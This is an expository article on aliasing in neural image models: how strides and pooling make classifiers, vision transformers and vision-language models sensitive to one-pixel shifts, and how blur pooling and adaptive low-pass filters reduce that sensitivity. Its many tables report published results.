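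Mouton and colleagues argue that strides can also make a network less sensitive to shifts. Subsampling by 4 turns a four-pixel shift into a shift of one place, which can help a network whose last layers treat each position separately instead of averaging over them. The benefit depends on neighbouring values being similar. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, they shifted test pictures by up to 10 pixels and measured how similar the outputs stayed, with 1 meaning outputs in the same proportions. A total stride of 8 lowered the similarity slightly with 2 × 2 max pooling, from 0.63 to 0.61, but raised it from 0.62 to 0.79 with 5 × 5 windows, which make neighbouring values more alike. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with large uniform areas, strides helped even with 2 × 2 windows.

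### Where classifiers subsample

Zhang lists the strided layers in five families of ImageNet classifiers. The list excludes the final global average, and the stride is 2 except where noted.

| Network | Strided convolutions | Max pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 (stride 4) | 3 | – |
| VGG | – | 5 | – |
| ResNet | 4 | 1 | – |
| DenseNet | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 5 | – | – |

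Despite their different designs, all five have a total stride of 32. How much aliasing each layer causes depends on the operations just before it subsamples. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, call this part of the network the aliasing critical path. It begins after the last operation that can add fine detail, such as an activation, and ends at the subsampling. Only filters on this path can remove all the detail that would otherwise alias.

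ResNet applies a 7 × 7 convolution before its first subsampling, which is wide enough to act as a reasonable low-pass filter if training gives it suitable weights. Max pooling comes next, and because taking a maximum is nonlinear, it can add fine detail just before the layer subsamples. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) compares max pooling with plain subsampling on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a measure that is zero when there is no aliasing. Max pooling averaged 0.26 and plain subsampling 0.17, though both varied widely from image to image. Later in the network, 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 2 have only a little room for a low-pass filter.

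The skip connections downsample without blurring first. A skip connection is a shortcut that adds a block's input to its output. When the block halves the resolution, the shortcut must do the same, and ResNet uses a 1 × 1 convolution with stride 2 for this. A 1 × 1 kernel multiplies each value by a weight without combining it with its neighbours, so it scales all frequencies equally and cannot blur. With stride 2, the convolution also skips three quarters of the positions. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) shows an example in which such a convolution removes one of the two white lines in a picture.

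Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these differences by adding a fixed filter, three weights wide, at one kind of site at a time in a ResNet-50. The unmodified network classified 76.49% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Accuracy rose to 77.15% with the filter at the strided skip connections and to 76.88% at the strided blocks. It barely changed at the max pooling layer (76.56%) and fell to 76.10% at the first convolution. This order makes sense if the filter helps where the network cannot learn its own and only removes useful detail elsewhere. The evidence is indirect because the experiment measured accuracy, not aliasing. The benefit also isn't universal. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters*, blurring before the strided skips made no significant difference to a ResNet18 that classified flowers, but it raised the accuracy of a similar network with 3 × 3 filters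 fixed in advance from 72% to 81%.

Vision transformers do most of their subsampling in one step. They cut the picture into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, point out that this patch embedding is a convolution with a kernel width and stride of 16. That stride lowers the Nyquist limit to 1/32 cycle per pixel, so a filter that prevented all aliasing would remove every wave shorter than 32 pixels. Michaeli and Soudry think this would remove too much, so they replace the single step with several smaller ones.

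Transformers also have sources of position dependence that convolutional networks lack. Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) examined each module in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*. Self-attention, which passes information between tokens, is equivariant to shifts by whole patches when every token can attend to every other. Many variants save computation by restricting attention to fixed windows or to a subsample of the tokens, and both restrictions break equivariance. The positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the image, also breaks it. A standard vision transformer therefore isn't equivariant even to shifts of exactly 16 pixels.

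### Whether networks learn their own filters

A convolutional network could in principle learn to blur before it subsamples, except in the 1 × 1 skip connections. Several small kernels in a row can combine into a wider filter. But the usual training objective does little to encourage blurring. Developers commonly train on random crops, so a picture and the same picture moved by one pixel are equally likely to appear in training. Azulay and Weiss argue, however, that a network can satisfy the objective by becoming invariant to shifts only for pictures like those in the training set. These pictures are less varied than they might seem. Nearly all the ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face.

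Zhang tested whether training gives a network an incentive to keep good blur filters by starting with such filters and letting training adjust them. Accuracy held, but consistency, the share of cases in which two shifted copies of a picture receive the same class, fell from 98.0% to 97.5% with three-weight filters and from 98.4% to 97.3% with five-weight filters. Training had moved the filters away from the weights that best protected against shifts. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) derives two additional training objectives that penalise aliasing in strided layers, which would provide that incentive.

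Learned filters can still match or exceed the accuracy of fixed low-pass filters, as Arizumi (2022) found in *Studying inductive biases in image classification task* by inserting trainable filters just before the subsampling in a ResNet50. That doesn't contradict Zhang's result, because a filter can help accuracy without removing all the detail that makes the output depend on position.

Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, looked for aliasing inside trained networks. They split each strided layer into its dense operation and its subsampling, then compared the Fourier transforms of the feature maps before and after the second step. At stride 2, each frequency in the smaller map is the average of four components of the larger one, of which one belongs there and three are aliases. Ribeiro and Schön counted a component as significant if its strength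 exceeded a tenth of the strongest frequency in the smaller map. This gave four categories:

- no pass: no component is significant;
- non-aliased: only the legitimate component is;
- aliased: only one component is, and it is an alias;
- aliased-tangled: several are, so the network receives their sum.

In a ResNet34 trained on ImageNet, roughly half of all frequencies were aliased, most of them tangled, and the share was highest in the deepest layers. This share ignores the strength of each frequency, so it does not mean that half the energy in the maps came from aliasing. The network classified 73.3% of the test pictures correctly but had evidently not learned to filter out the aliases.

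A second experiment suggests how networks can classify accurately despite aliasing. Ribeiro and Schön generated 32 × 32 pictures of wave patterns with random positions and added noise, and trained networks to sort them into 400 classes by frequency. Subsampling makes many of these patterns indistinguishable within a single feature map. A ResNet20 that subsampled twice still reached 99.2% accuracy, with more than half the frequencies in its subsampled maps aliased. ResNets also outperformed fully connected networks, which don't subsample at all. Adding feature maps to each layer helped networks classify noisy pictures, but adding layers did not.

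Their proposed explanation is redundancy between feature maps. Two waves from the first section, at 1/8 and 3/8 cycle per pixel, show how this could work. Subsampling by 2 makes them identical. But suppose that, before subsampling, one map averages neighbouring pixels and another takes half their difference. The coarse wave then keeps 92% of its height in the first map and 38% in the second, and the fine wave has the reverse. A later layer can tell the waves apart by comparing the two maps, even though both maps are aliased. This preserves information, but each map is still just as sensitive to shifts. A network has to learn the comparison from examples, and here the training pictures included every pattern at many positions.

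The extent of aliasing was also a poor predictor of mistakes, as it was almost identical in the ImageNet pictures that the ResNet34 classified correctly and those it got wrong. When Ribeiro and Schön attacked the network with 100 steps of PGD, the share of aliased frequencies rose only slightly, and they concluded that aliasing did not appear to be the main weakness the attack exploited. However, their measure only counts how many frequencies are aliased, so an attack could change the size or sign of existing aliases without changing the count.

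## How often a one-pixel shift changes a prediction

Shifting an ordinary photograph by one pixel changes the class that a standard ImageNet classifier predicts in about 2% to 14% of cases. The rate depends on the network and on how researchers make the shift. It rises to about 30% for some networks when the photograph is a small inset on a black background. A network's internal representation of an image changes more often than the predicted class does.

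### Measures of stability

Let a(I, Δ) equal 1 if a network assigns the same class to image I and to a copy shifted by Δ, and 0 if it does not. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, use two averages of this quantity:

consistency = mean over I and Δ of a(I, Δ)

worst-case robustness = mean over I of the minimum over Δ of a(I, Δ)

Consistency is the chance that a random shift leaves the predicted class unchanged. Worst-case robustness is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under every allowed shift, so it can't exceed consistency. The gap between them shows how concentrated the changes are in particular images. There are eight possible shifts of up to one pixel in each direction. For ResNet50, a random one of these changes the class 5.5% of the time, and at least one of them changes it for about 14% of images. If the shifts' effects were independent, the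 second figure would be 36%, so the changes are concentrated in a minority of images.

Azulay and Weiss shift each picture by one pixel and report how often the top class changes. They also report the mean absolute change, which is the average size of the change in probability for the class that ranked first before the shift. They include this second measure because a trivial change in probability can swap two classes that were almost tied.

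Comparing only the predicted classes can also miss changes inside the network. Before choosing a class, a classifier typically summarises the picture as a list of 512 to 2,048 numbers, called a representation, which other programs can use for tasks such as image search. To test whether the representation is stable, Shifman and Weiss search 1,300 pictures of the same class for the one with the most similar representation, then check whether a shifted copy of the original picture has the same closest match. This test is strict because when two candidates match almost equally well, a tiny change in the representation can change which one is closest.

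### Four ways to change a picture by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss tested VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 from the software package Keras, and VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 from PyTorch. All are now several generations old. They drew 1,000 random ImageNet pictures and changed them in four ways:

- crop: cut a random square from the photograph, resize it to 224 × 224 pixels, and shift the square diagonally by one pixel;
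- black background: shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random on a black 224 × 224 canvas, and move it by one pixel;
- filled background: do the same, but fill the canvas with colours blended from nearby parts of the photograph;
- rescaling: leave the small photograph in place on black and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

With ordinary crops, a one-pixel shift changed the top class in 5% (VGG16) to 14% (ResNet50) of cases for the Keras networks, and in between 6% and 7% for all three PyTorch networks. On a black background, the top class changed in 18% to 20% of cases for the PyTorch networks and 29% for the Keras ResNet50. ResNet50 has nominally the same architecture in both packages, yet its rate with crops was more than twice as high in Keras, so the pattern of strides can't be the only factor affecting the rate.

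The mean absolute change was 3 to 6 percentage points with crops and 3 to 9 on a black background. These averages include many pictures with almost no change, so the change was much larger for some others.

In these tests, nobody searched for a shift that would change the prediction. Azulay and Weiss call the differences imperceptible to a human, but they judged this by looking at example pairs themselves, without testing human participants. Their claim is plausible for the shifts, because a person's gaze wanders by more than a pixel of a typical picture.

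The 30% figure also depends on an unusual kind of input. When Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the inset, a one-pixel shift or rescaling changed the prediction about 10% of the time for insets near 220 pixels. The rate for the more modern networks was about 30% near 100 pixels.

### Crop shifts in newer models

Shifman and Weiss simulated a slight turn of the camera. They resized each picture to 256 × 256 pixels, took a 224 × 224 crop and moved the crop window, so that one strip of the scene left the view and another entered it. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the labelled object stayed inside every possible crop, so a shift could not change the prediction by pushing the object out of view.

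The models include two sizes of ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, and two models trained on very large image collections. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion images paired with text, and DINOv2, a vision transformer, was trained on images without labels. AFC (alias-free convnet) is a ConvNeXt-T modified to guarantee the same output after any circular shift. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns are for one-pixel shifts.

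| Model | Accuracy | Same class, random shift | Same class, every shift | Same neighbour, random shift | Same neighbour, every shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 | 96.1 | 89.8 | 83.1 | 59.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 62.4 |
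| AFC | 74.9 | 99.1 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 89.8 |

*Lost in Translation* reports in its abstract that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the representation of about 40% of pictures in OpenCLIP and DINOv2. This is a worst-case figure, since at least one of the possible shifts changes the retrieved neighbour for 43% of pictures in OpenCLIP and 38% in DINOv2. A random shift changes it for only 18% and 15%, respectively. Predicted classes change far less often, with a random one-pixel shift changing the class 2.4% of the time in DINOv2.

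A shift can change the nearest neighbour without making the match worse. When Shifman and Weiss took all 1,024 crops of a photograph of a baby with a lens cap, DINOv2's nearest neighbour alternated between four training pictures as the crop moved, but they note that all four resembled the original. The share of pictures with an unstable neighbour in DINOv2 also depends on the collection, and was 25% on Places365, a set of photographs of scenes, instead of 38%.

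The predicted class can be stable simply because the network is confident. ResNet50 has a less stable representation than OpenCLIP, yet its predicted class is at least as stable. Tests that count only class changes can therefore overstate how robust a network would be in a task that uses its representation directly.

DINOv2's much larger training set has brought no visible advantage in stability. ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet in the usual way, is slightly more stable on all four measures, though with 1,000 pictures the small differences could be chance. The table therefore offers little support for some researchers' expectation that huge training sets would make models robust without any special design.

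Transformers' predictions also change under circular shifts, which bring no new content into the picture. Michaeli and Soudry tested XCiT, a transformer that begins with a few convolutional layers. Its predicted class stayed the same after 91.4% of random shifts in the small version and 83.7% in the smaller "nano" version. They then counted a picture as correct only if the network classified it correctly after every shift of up to six pixels in each direction. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% in the small version and from 70.4% to 50.9% in the nano version.

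### Vision-language models

Vision-language models combine an image encoder with a language model to answer questions about pictures. The main measurements of their shift sensitivity use shifts of several pixels, so they are not directly comparable with the one-pixel figures.

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) circularly shifted pictures left and right by 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels. They asked questions with a small set of possible answers and normally turned off random sampling, so the same input would produce the same answer. In five open models, 4% to 8% of the shifts changed the answer, and the answer changed at least once for 11% to 24% of the pictures. The closed models were no better, with GPT-4o changing its answer after 8% of shifts, affecting 19% of pictures, and Gemini 2.0 Flash after 7%, affecting 17%. Both of these results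 come from only 560 pictures, and neither model is current.

Smaller shifts can also change an answer. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, but "no" after a shift of two pixels. Its probability for the answer swung widely from one position to the next, so the two answers were not nearly tied. On the benchmark SeedBench, shifts changed at least one answer for 31% of counting questions but only 14% of questions about the scene as a whole.

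In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found similar rates in the newer Qwen3-VL-2B. Circular shifts changed 6.2% of its answers and affected 16.8% of pictures. Among 27,944 shifted pictures, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct. Accuracy therefore fell by only about 0.3 percentage points, so nearly all of the instability would go unnoticed if only average accuracy were reported.

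Larger models were not more stable either. Wani and colleagues measured the share of pictures for which at least one change flipped the answer, this time including rotation, scaling and added text as well as shifts. The share rose from 38% in Qwen3-VL-2B to 48% in the 4B version, and from 47% in Gemma-3 4B to 67% in the 12B version, although the larger model was more accurate in both cases.

It is unclear how much of this is due to aliasing. A circular shift of 16 pixels moves a strip of the picture to the opposite edge, which may leave a visible seam. The language model can also be unstable by itself. When Rosenfeld and colleagues reworded the question but kept the picture the same, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer at least once for about a third of the questions in one benchmark.

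### Causes other than aliasing

The AFC results give a rough estimate of how much new content at the border contributes. A circular shift cannot change AFC's output, so any change after a crop shift must come from the pixels that entered or left. A random one-pixel crop shift changes the predicted class in 3.9% of cases for ConvNeXt-T and in 0.95% for AFC. This suggests that about a quarter of ConvNeXt-T's changes come from the border and the rest from aliasing and other effects that AFC's design removes. At nine pixels the rates are 7.2% and 3.4%, so the border accounts for nearly half. The estimate is rough because the two networks differ in accuracy and may differ in other ways that affect stability.

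AFC's design also removes the effects of zero padding. Convolutional layers usually surround their input with a border of zeros so that the kernel can cover the edges. A network can use these zeros to locate an object in the picture. Biscione and Bowers tested a remedy by Kayhan and van Gemert, which widens the border from one zero to two so that every weight in a 3 × 3 kernel is applied to every value in the map. They trained networks on objects 50 pixels wide at the left of a 224-pixel canvas and tested them across the whole canvas. The wider border and blurring before subsampling each helped a version of VGG16 only slightly. Pretraining on ImageNet helped far more, so for shifts this large, what a network has learned matters more than padding or aliasing.

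The final layers can also tie a network to particular positions. VGG16 normally ends in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position in the last feature map. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), its accuracy on handwritten digits dropped quickly as the digits moved away from the centre. A version with global average pooling was almost equally accurate at every position. Another version kept a periodic pattern of stronger and weaker positions, which the paper links to the pooling layers. Subsampling on a fixed grid would produce such a pattern, whereas a bias towards the centre would make accuracy decline steadily with distance. Biscione and Bowers found a similar checkerboard in a ResNet-50 without pretraining, which generalised poorly to new positions despite its global average pooling.

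In vision transformers, results also depend on how the image lines up with the patch boundaries. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tested how well the colour of each cell in a 512 × 512 picture of a coloured grid could be recovered from an image encoder's output. Cells that lay more fully inside one of the encoder's 16 × 16 patches were easier to recover than cells that crossed a boundary. Finer grids were generally harder, but two grids of nearly the same fineness could give quite different results because their cells lined up differently with the patches. Shifman and Weiss likewise saw DINOv2's probability for the correct class oscillate as the crop moved, which they attribute to its non-overlapping patches.

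Resizing differs from shifting because it recalculates every pixel instead of moving the existing ones. In the tests of Rosenfeld and colleagues, shrinking pictures to 90% of their size changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 8% of pictures, but LLaVA-1.5's for only 2%. LLaVA resizes its input to 336 × 336 pixels, which probably undoes most of the change. Stronger distortions do more damage. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open vision-language models on 49 kinds of image change and found the largest losses, up to 34 percentage points of accuracy, after resampling and geometric distortion. It did not test small shifts, so its results show that the models are sensitive to spatial changes in general, but don't identify aliasing as the cause.

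### Training images and strides

ImageNet pictures tend to be centred close-ups, so Azulay and Weiss tested whether networks are more stable on such pictures. They called a picture typical if its features in ResNet50's second-to-last layer closely matched those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The chance that a one-pixel shift would change the predicted class was close to zero for the most typical pictures and approached 30% for the least typical.

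All the pictures in this experiment were ordinary crops, so the black background does not explain the networks' instability. However, atypical pictures, such as a dog seen from a distance among other objects, may also be harder to classify. If a network gives two classes similar scores, a small disturbance is enough to change its prediction. One network's confidence predicted how stable other networks would be on the same picture, though apparently less well than typicality did.

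Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly altered pictures made networks more stable, but mostly within the range of sizes used in training. They trained three ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10: one on unaltered pictures, one on pictures randomly shrunk and moved around a black background, and one on pictures randomly enlarged and cropped. Neither of the two networks trained on altered pictures learned to ignore shifts in general.

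Later training can also weaken a network's ability to recognise objects in different positions. Biscione and Bowers trained networks to recognise rendered three-dimensional objects anywhere on a canvas with at least 95% accuracy. After further training on the same kinds of object in a single position, average accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.6%. They suggest that the networks had learned to ignore the areas where objects no longer appeared.

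Azulay and Weiss built a CIFAR-10 network without subsampling, which made it fully shift-invariant. Its training pictures were no more varied than those of its strided counterpart, so comparing the two helps to separate the effect of strides from the effect of training. Without strides, predictions were stable despite the narrow training set. With strides, stability depended on whether the network had learned to compensate during training, which explains why predictions were so much more stable for typical pictures. However, the experiment used only small pictures, and their black background meant that no new content entered at the border.

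## Blurring before subsampling

A network without strides is stable but takes too much computation for large photographs. Blur pooling keeps the strides and adds a fixed low-pass filter before each subsampling step. In most tests it makes classifiers more consistent under shifts, usually by a few percentage points, and often slightly more accurate. But it doesn't make them shift invariant, and two studies found that it didn't improve stability.

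### The construction

Before 2019, researchers treated max pooling and blurred downsampling as alternatives. Max pooling gave better accuracy, while averaging gave less aliasing. Zhang pointed out that a network can use both by blurring between a layer's dense operation and its subsampling. In the formulas below, the innermost operation runs first. The layer's own window or kernel has width k, the stride is s and the blur has width m.

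| Layer | Original | With blur pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | Subsampleₛ(Maxₖ(x)) | Subsampleₛ(Blurₘ(Maxₖ(x))) |
| Strided convolution and ReLU | ReLU(Subsampleₛ(Convₖ(x))) | Subsampleₛ(Blurₘ(ReLU(Convₖ(x)))) |
| Average pooling | Subsampleₛ(Avgₖ(x)) | Subsampleₛ(Blurₘ(x)) |

In practice, software combines the last two steps by computing the blur only at the positions it keeps. For average pooling, Zhang replaces the average with a stronger filter.

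In the second row, the ReLU has moved ahead of the subsampling. This makes no difference by itself, because a ReLU treats every value separately. But it lets the blur remove the fine detail that the ReLU creates where it cuts off negative values. The order also matters for max pooling. When Zhang blurred with a filter seven weights wide before taking the maximum, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.2% to 92.6% and consistency from 98.8% to 98.6%.

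The three main filters have weights in the proportions (1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), which come from applying (1, 1) once, twice and four times. For a two-dimensional map, Zhang multiplies a vertical copy of the weights by a horizontal one and divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1. The three-weight filter becomes a 3 × 3 table with rows 1, 2, 1; 2, 4, 2; and 1, 2, 1, all divided by 16. Training doesn't change these weights.

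The extra computation is modest for max pooling. In a VGG13 network for CIFAR-10, computing the maximum at every position added 3.0% to the running time, and the blur added another 5.5% to 9.3%, depending on its width. Strided convolutions require more extra computation, because the layer has to run at stride 1 and evaluate its kernels at four times as many positions. For this reason, Zhang did not add a blur to the first strided convolution in ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNetV2.

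### What the blur guarantees

The row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 from the earlier example has the dense maximum 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. With the ends of the row joined, the filter (1, 2, 1)/4 turns this into

0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75.

Subsampling by 2 keeps 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1. If the original row first shifts by one pixel, subsampling keeps 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. Without the blur, the two results were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1. The blurred results are closer to each other, and both add up to 3, so global average pooling returns 0.75 for both.

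The sums are equal because the filter removes the dense row's alternating component, which has frequency 1/2. Apart from the row's total, only this component affects the sum after a stride of 2. The share of frequency 1/2 that a filter passes is the sum of its weights with alternating signs, which is zero for all three filters: 1 − 1, 1 − 2 + 1 and 1 − 4 + 6 − 4 + 1. In two dimensions, the patterns that fold to frequency zero alternate across the map, down it or in both directions, and the filters remove them all. Therefore, even with the weakest filter, an average taken directly after the subsampling is invariant to circular shifts.

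This guarantee would extend through any number of strides if everything else in the network were linear. For example, a wave at 1/4 cycle per pixel becomes a wave at 1/2 after the first stride, and the blur before the second stride removes it. Convolutions between the strides can strengthen, weaken or move a wave, but they can't restore one that a blur has removed. A network of only convolutions, blurred strides and a global average would be exactly invariant to circular shifts, even with the filter (1, 1)/2.

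If a real network blurs before every stride, any remaining sensitivity to circular shifts must therefore enter through later nonlinear steps. These respond to individual values, which still differ in the example. The filter only halves the wave at 1/4 cycle per pixel, the new Nyquist limit. One alignment of the grid samples the wave's crests and troughs, and the other samples the points where it crosses its average. If a later layer subtracts 0.8 and applies a ReLU, part of the first row survives but none of the second does. All three filters remove the alternating component equally well, so stronger filters should help by leaving less of other waves like this one.

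### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Zhang retrained standard ImageNet classifiers with each filter and compared the predicted classes for two random crops of the same picture. ResNet50's consistency rose from 89.2% by 0.8 points with the two-weight filter, 1.7 with the three-weight filter and 2.1 with the five-weight filter. The strongest of these removed about a fifth of the disagreements. ResNet101, which has twice as many layers, was only 0.6 points more consistent than ResNet50. Accuracy also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 points. The five-weight filter gave these results in other networks, all in percent:

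| Network | Consistency, original | Consistency, blurred | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.18 | 82.51 | 56.55 | 56.58 |
| VGG16 | 88.52 | 90.19 | 71.59 | 72.33 |
| ResNet18 | 85.11 | 88.25 | 69.74 | 71.38 |
| ResNet50 | 89.20 | 91.31 | 76.16 | 77.04 |
| DenseNet121 | 88.81 | 90.39 | 74.43 | 75.03 |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.50 | 87.79 | 71.88 | 72.50 |

The gains on CIFAR-10 were much larger when training didn't include shifted pictures. The consistency of VGG13 under circular shifts rose from 88.1% to 90.5%, 93.9% and 96.3% with the three main filters, and to 98.1% with the seven-weight filter (1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1). Accuracy on randomly shifted pictures rose from 87.4% to 93.0% with the widest filter.

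Training on shifted pictures provides much of the same benefit. It raised the original network's consistency to 96.6%, leaving less for the blur to improve. The seven-weight filter still raised consistency to 98.8%, but accuracy fell from 93.8% to 93.2%. The blur helped more in a stricter test, which counted a picture as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every shift up to a given size. In that test, a network with the seven-weight filter trained without shifted pictures did better than an unblurred network trained with them.

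Zhang also tested ResNet50 on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, fog and compression. The five-weight filter lowered the average error rate from 60.6% to 58.1%. It also lowered the benchmark's usual score, which divides a network's errors by AlexNet's on each kind of corruption, from 76.4 to 73.4.

ImageNet-P consists of short clips in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. The predicted class changed between neighbouring frames 7.9% of the time in the original network and 6.9% with the filter. For clips in which the picture only moves, the rate fell from 4.9% to 3.8%. The filter also made predictions more stable under noise and small rotations, but slightly less stable under changes in brightness. A blur should help with noise because it averages out random differences between neighbouring values. The filter also reduced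 errors on pictures that were already out of focus, which is more surprising.

### Where to put the filter

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that Zhang's filters remove more detail than necessary, partly because layers with wide kernels can learn their own blur filters. They also objected to Zhang's placement of the blur after the ReLU, where it must remove the detail that the ReLU creates because subsampling follows immediately. They instead blurred and subsampled the convolution's output before applying the ReLU, so that the layers between the ReLU and the next stride can use the detail it creates.

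Filtering ResNet-50's strided skip connections, strided blocks and max pooling layer, but not its first convolution, raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.49% to 77.47%. Filtering the skip connections alone gave about two thirds of this gain. Adding a filter after every convolutional layer reduced accuracy to 73.9% with three-weight filters and 68.0% with seven-weight ones.

The improvement was smaller in EfficientNet-B0, a network found by an automated search for high accuracy with little computation. Its accuracy rose from 76.40% to 76.65%. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the network's subsampling layers, which have some capacity to learn a filter because their kernels are at least three weights wide and they have no parallel skip connections.

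Vasconcelos and colleagues' filtered ResNet-50 also scored 70.0 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, compared with 73.4 for Zhang's. But the placement of the filters may explain little of this difference, because the two groups trained their networks differently. An unfiltered ResNet-50 trained for twice as long with Vasconcelos and colleagues' code scored 71.2, better than Zhang's filtered network. On sketches, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, Vasconcelos and colleagues' filters raised accuracy from 24.4% to 25.2%, while Zhang's network reached 24.1%.

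These figures don't show which placement protects better against shifts. Ghildyal and Liu (2022) tested this in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, using a program that compares the feature maps of two pictures to measure how alike they look. With it, they chose which of two distorted copies was closer to an original picture, then shifted both copies by one pixel and checked whether the choice changed.

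People often fail to notice a one-pixel shift. Ghildyal and Liu showed participants pairs of pictures side by side and told them that one picture might have moved. The 30 participants who passed an attention check judged the pictures to be the same in 93% of trials when they were identical, 81% when one was shifted by one pixel, and 56% when it was shifted by two.

The original program's choice, based on AlexNet, changed 2.9% of the time. AlexNet's first convolution has a stride of 4, which Ghildyal and Liu reduced to 2, leaving the rest of the downsampling to blur pooling. The rate then fell to 1.5% with the blur after the ReLU, as Zhang proposed, and to 2.1% with the blur before it. With the first convolution at stride 1, the rates were 0.7% and 0.6%, respectively. Zhang's placement was therefore more stable when the convolution skipped positions, but the order hardly mattered when it didn't.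 Filtering the strided skip connections improved agreement with human judgements but had little effect on stability.

### Why accuracy rose

A low-pass filter removes information, but it can still improve a classifier's accuracy because the fine detail it removes would otherwise distort the coarse structure during subsampling.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest two ways in which aliasing could hurt accuracy. It could corrupt useful features, or it could lead a network to rely on false patterns that don't occur in new pictures. To see which detail the networks used, they divided the frequencies in the test pictures into 16 bands and removed one band at a time. The filtered network was more accurate than the original whichever band was missing, but a network trained on heavily altered pictures beat the original only when the lowest frequencies were missing. Filtering thus helped with both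 coarse and fine detail, as one might expect if aliasing corrupts the whole range. But this evidence is indirect, because the test did not measure aliasing inside the networks.

Zhang instead explains the gain in accuracy as regularisation, meaning that blurring discourages the network from fitting accidental features of the training pictures. A network that is less sensitive to shifts learns about many positions from each picture, much as if it had trained on shifted copies. The CIFAR-10 results for VGG13 fit this explanation well, since blurring improved accuracy only when training lacked shifted copies. But standard ImageNet training already shifts the pictures by cropping them at random, and blurring improved accuracy there too.

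When Vasconcelos and colleagues doubled the length of training, the benefit of filtering shrank from 1.0 to 0.4 points, so part of the original gain may have come from faster learning. But when they also heavily altered the training images, filtering added 1.1 points, raising accuracy from 77.3% to 78.5%. Filtering and altering the images therefore don't simply substitute for each other.

A blur also lets each value depend on a larger part of the picture, which could help even without reducing aliasing. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with a version that widened the receptive field further by subsampling during the blur, before the layer's own convolution. It was less accurate than their preferred version. In the strided blocks it reached 76.6% against 76.9%, and in max pooling 74.9% against 76.6%. A larger receptive field is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement.

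Adding a blur also changes the weights a network learns. Zhang found that the convolution kernels throughout VGG13 became smoother, and more so with stronger blur filters. The final network therefore differs from the original in more than its downsampling layers, so it is hard to attribute the whole gain in accuracy to reduced aliasing.

### Filters that adapt to the picture

A fixed blur treats a patch of fine texture and a patch of clear sky in the same way. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, let the network choose a filter for each position. They also divided the feature maps into eight groups, each with its own filters, because some maps capture sharp edges and others capture broad patches of colour. The filtered value at row i and column j of a map in group g is

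Y(i, j) = Σ w(p, q) · X(i + p, j + q),

where X is the unfiltered map, and p and q run over the positions in a small window. The weights w depend on i, j and g. A small convolutional layer computes them from the feature maps, and a softmax function makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1. The network then subsamples the result as usual.

Zou and colleagues found that the learned filters blurred areas with fine detail more than smooth areas. They compared the learned filters with Zhang's fixed filters in ResNet-101 and also tested all the networks on video frames, which none had seen in training.

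| Filter | Accuracy | Consistency | Accuracy on video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 90.6 | 67.6 |
| Fixed, 3 × 3 | 78.4 | 91.6 | 68.8 |
| Fixed, 5 × 5 | 77.7 | 91.8 | 67.0 |
| Adaptive, 3 × 3 | 79.0 | 91.8 | 69.9 |
| Adaptive, 5 × 5 | 78.6 | 92.2 | 69.1 |

The adaptive filters improved consistency by only 0.2 to 0.4 points over fixed filters of the same size, but they improved accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points. So their main advantage in this test was preserving more useful detail. The 5 × 5 fixed filter did not improve accuracy.

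Results were similar for a network that outlines individual objects. Zou and colleagues ran it on two overlapping crops of the same picture and counted an object as consistent if its two outlines overlapped by more than 90%. The share of consistent objects was 62.9% without a filter, 66.0% with a fixed filter and 67.0% with adaptive filters.

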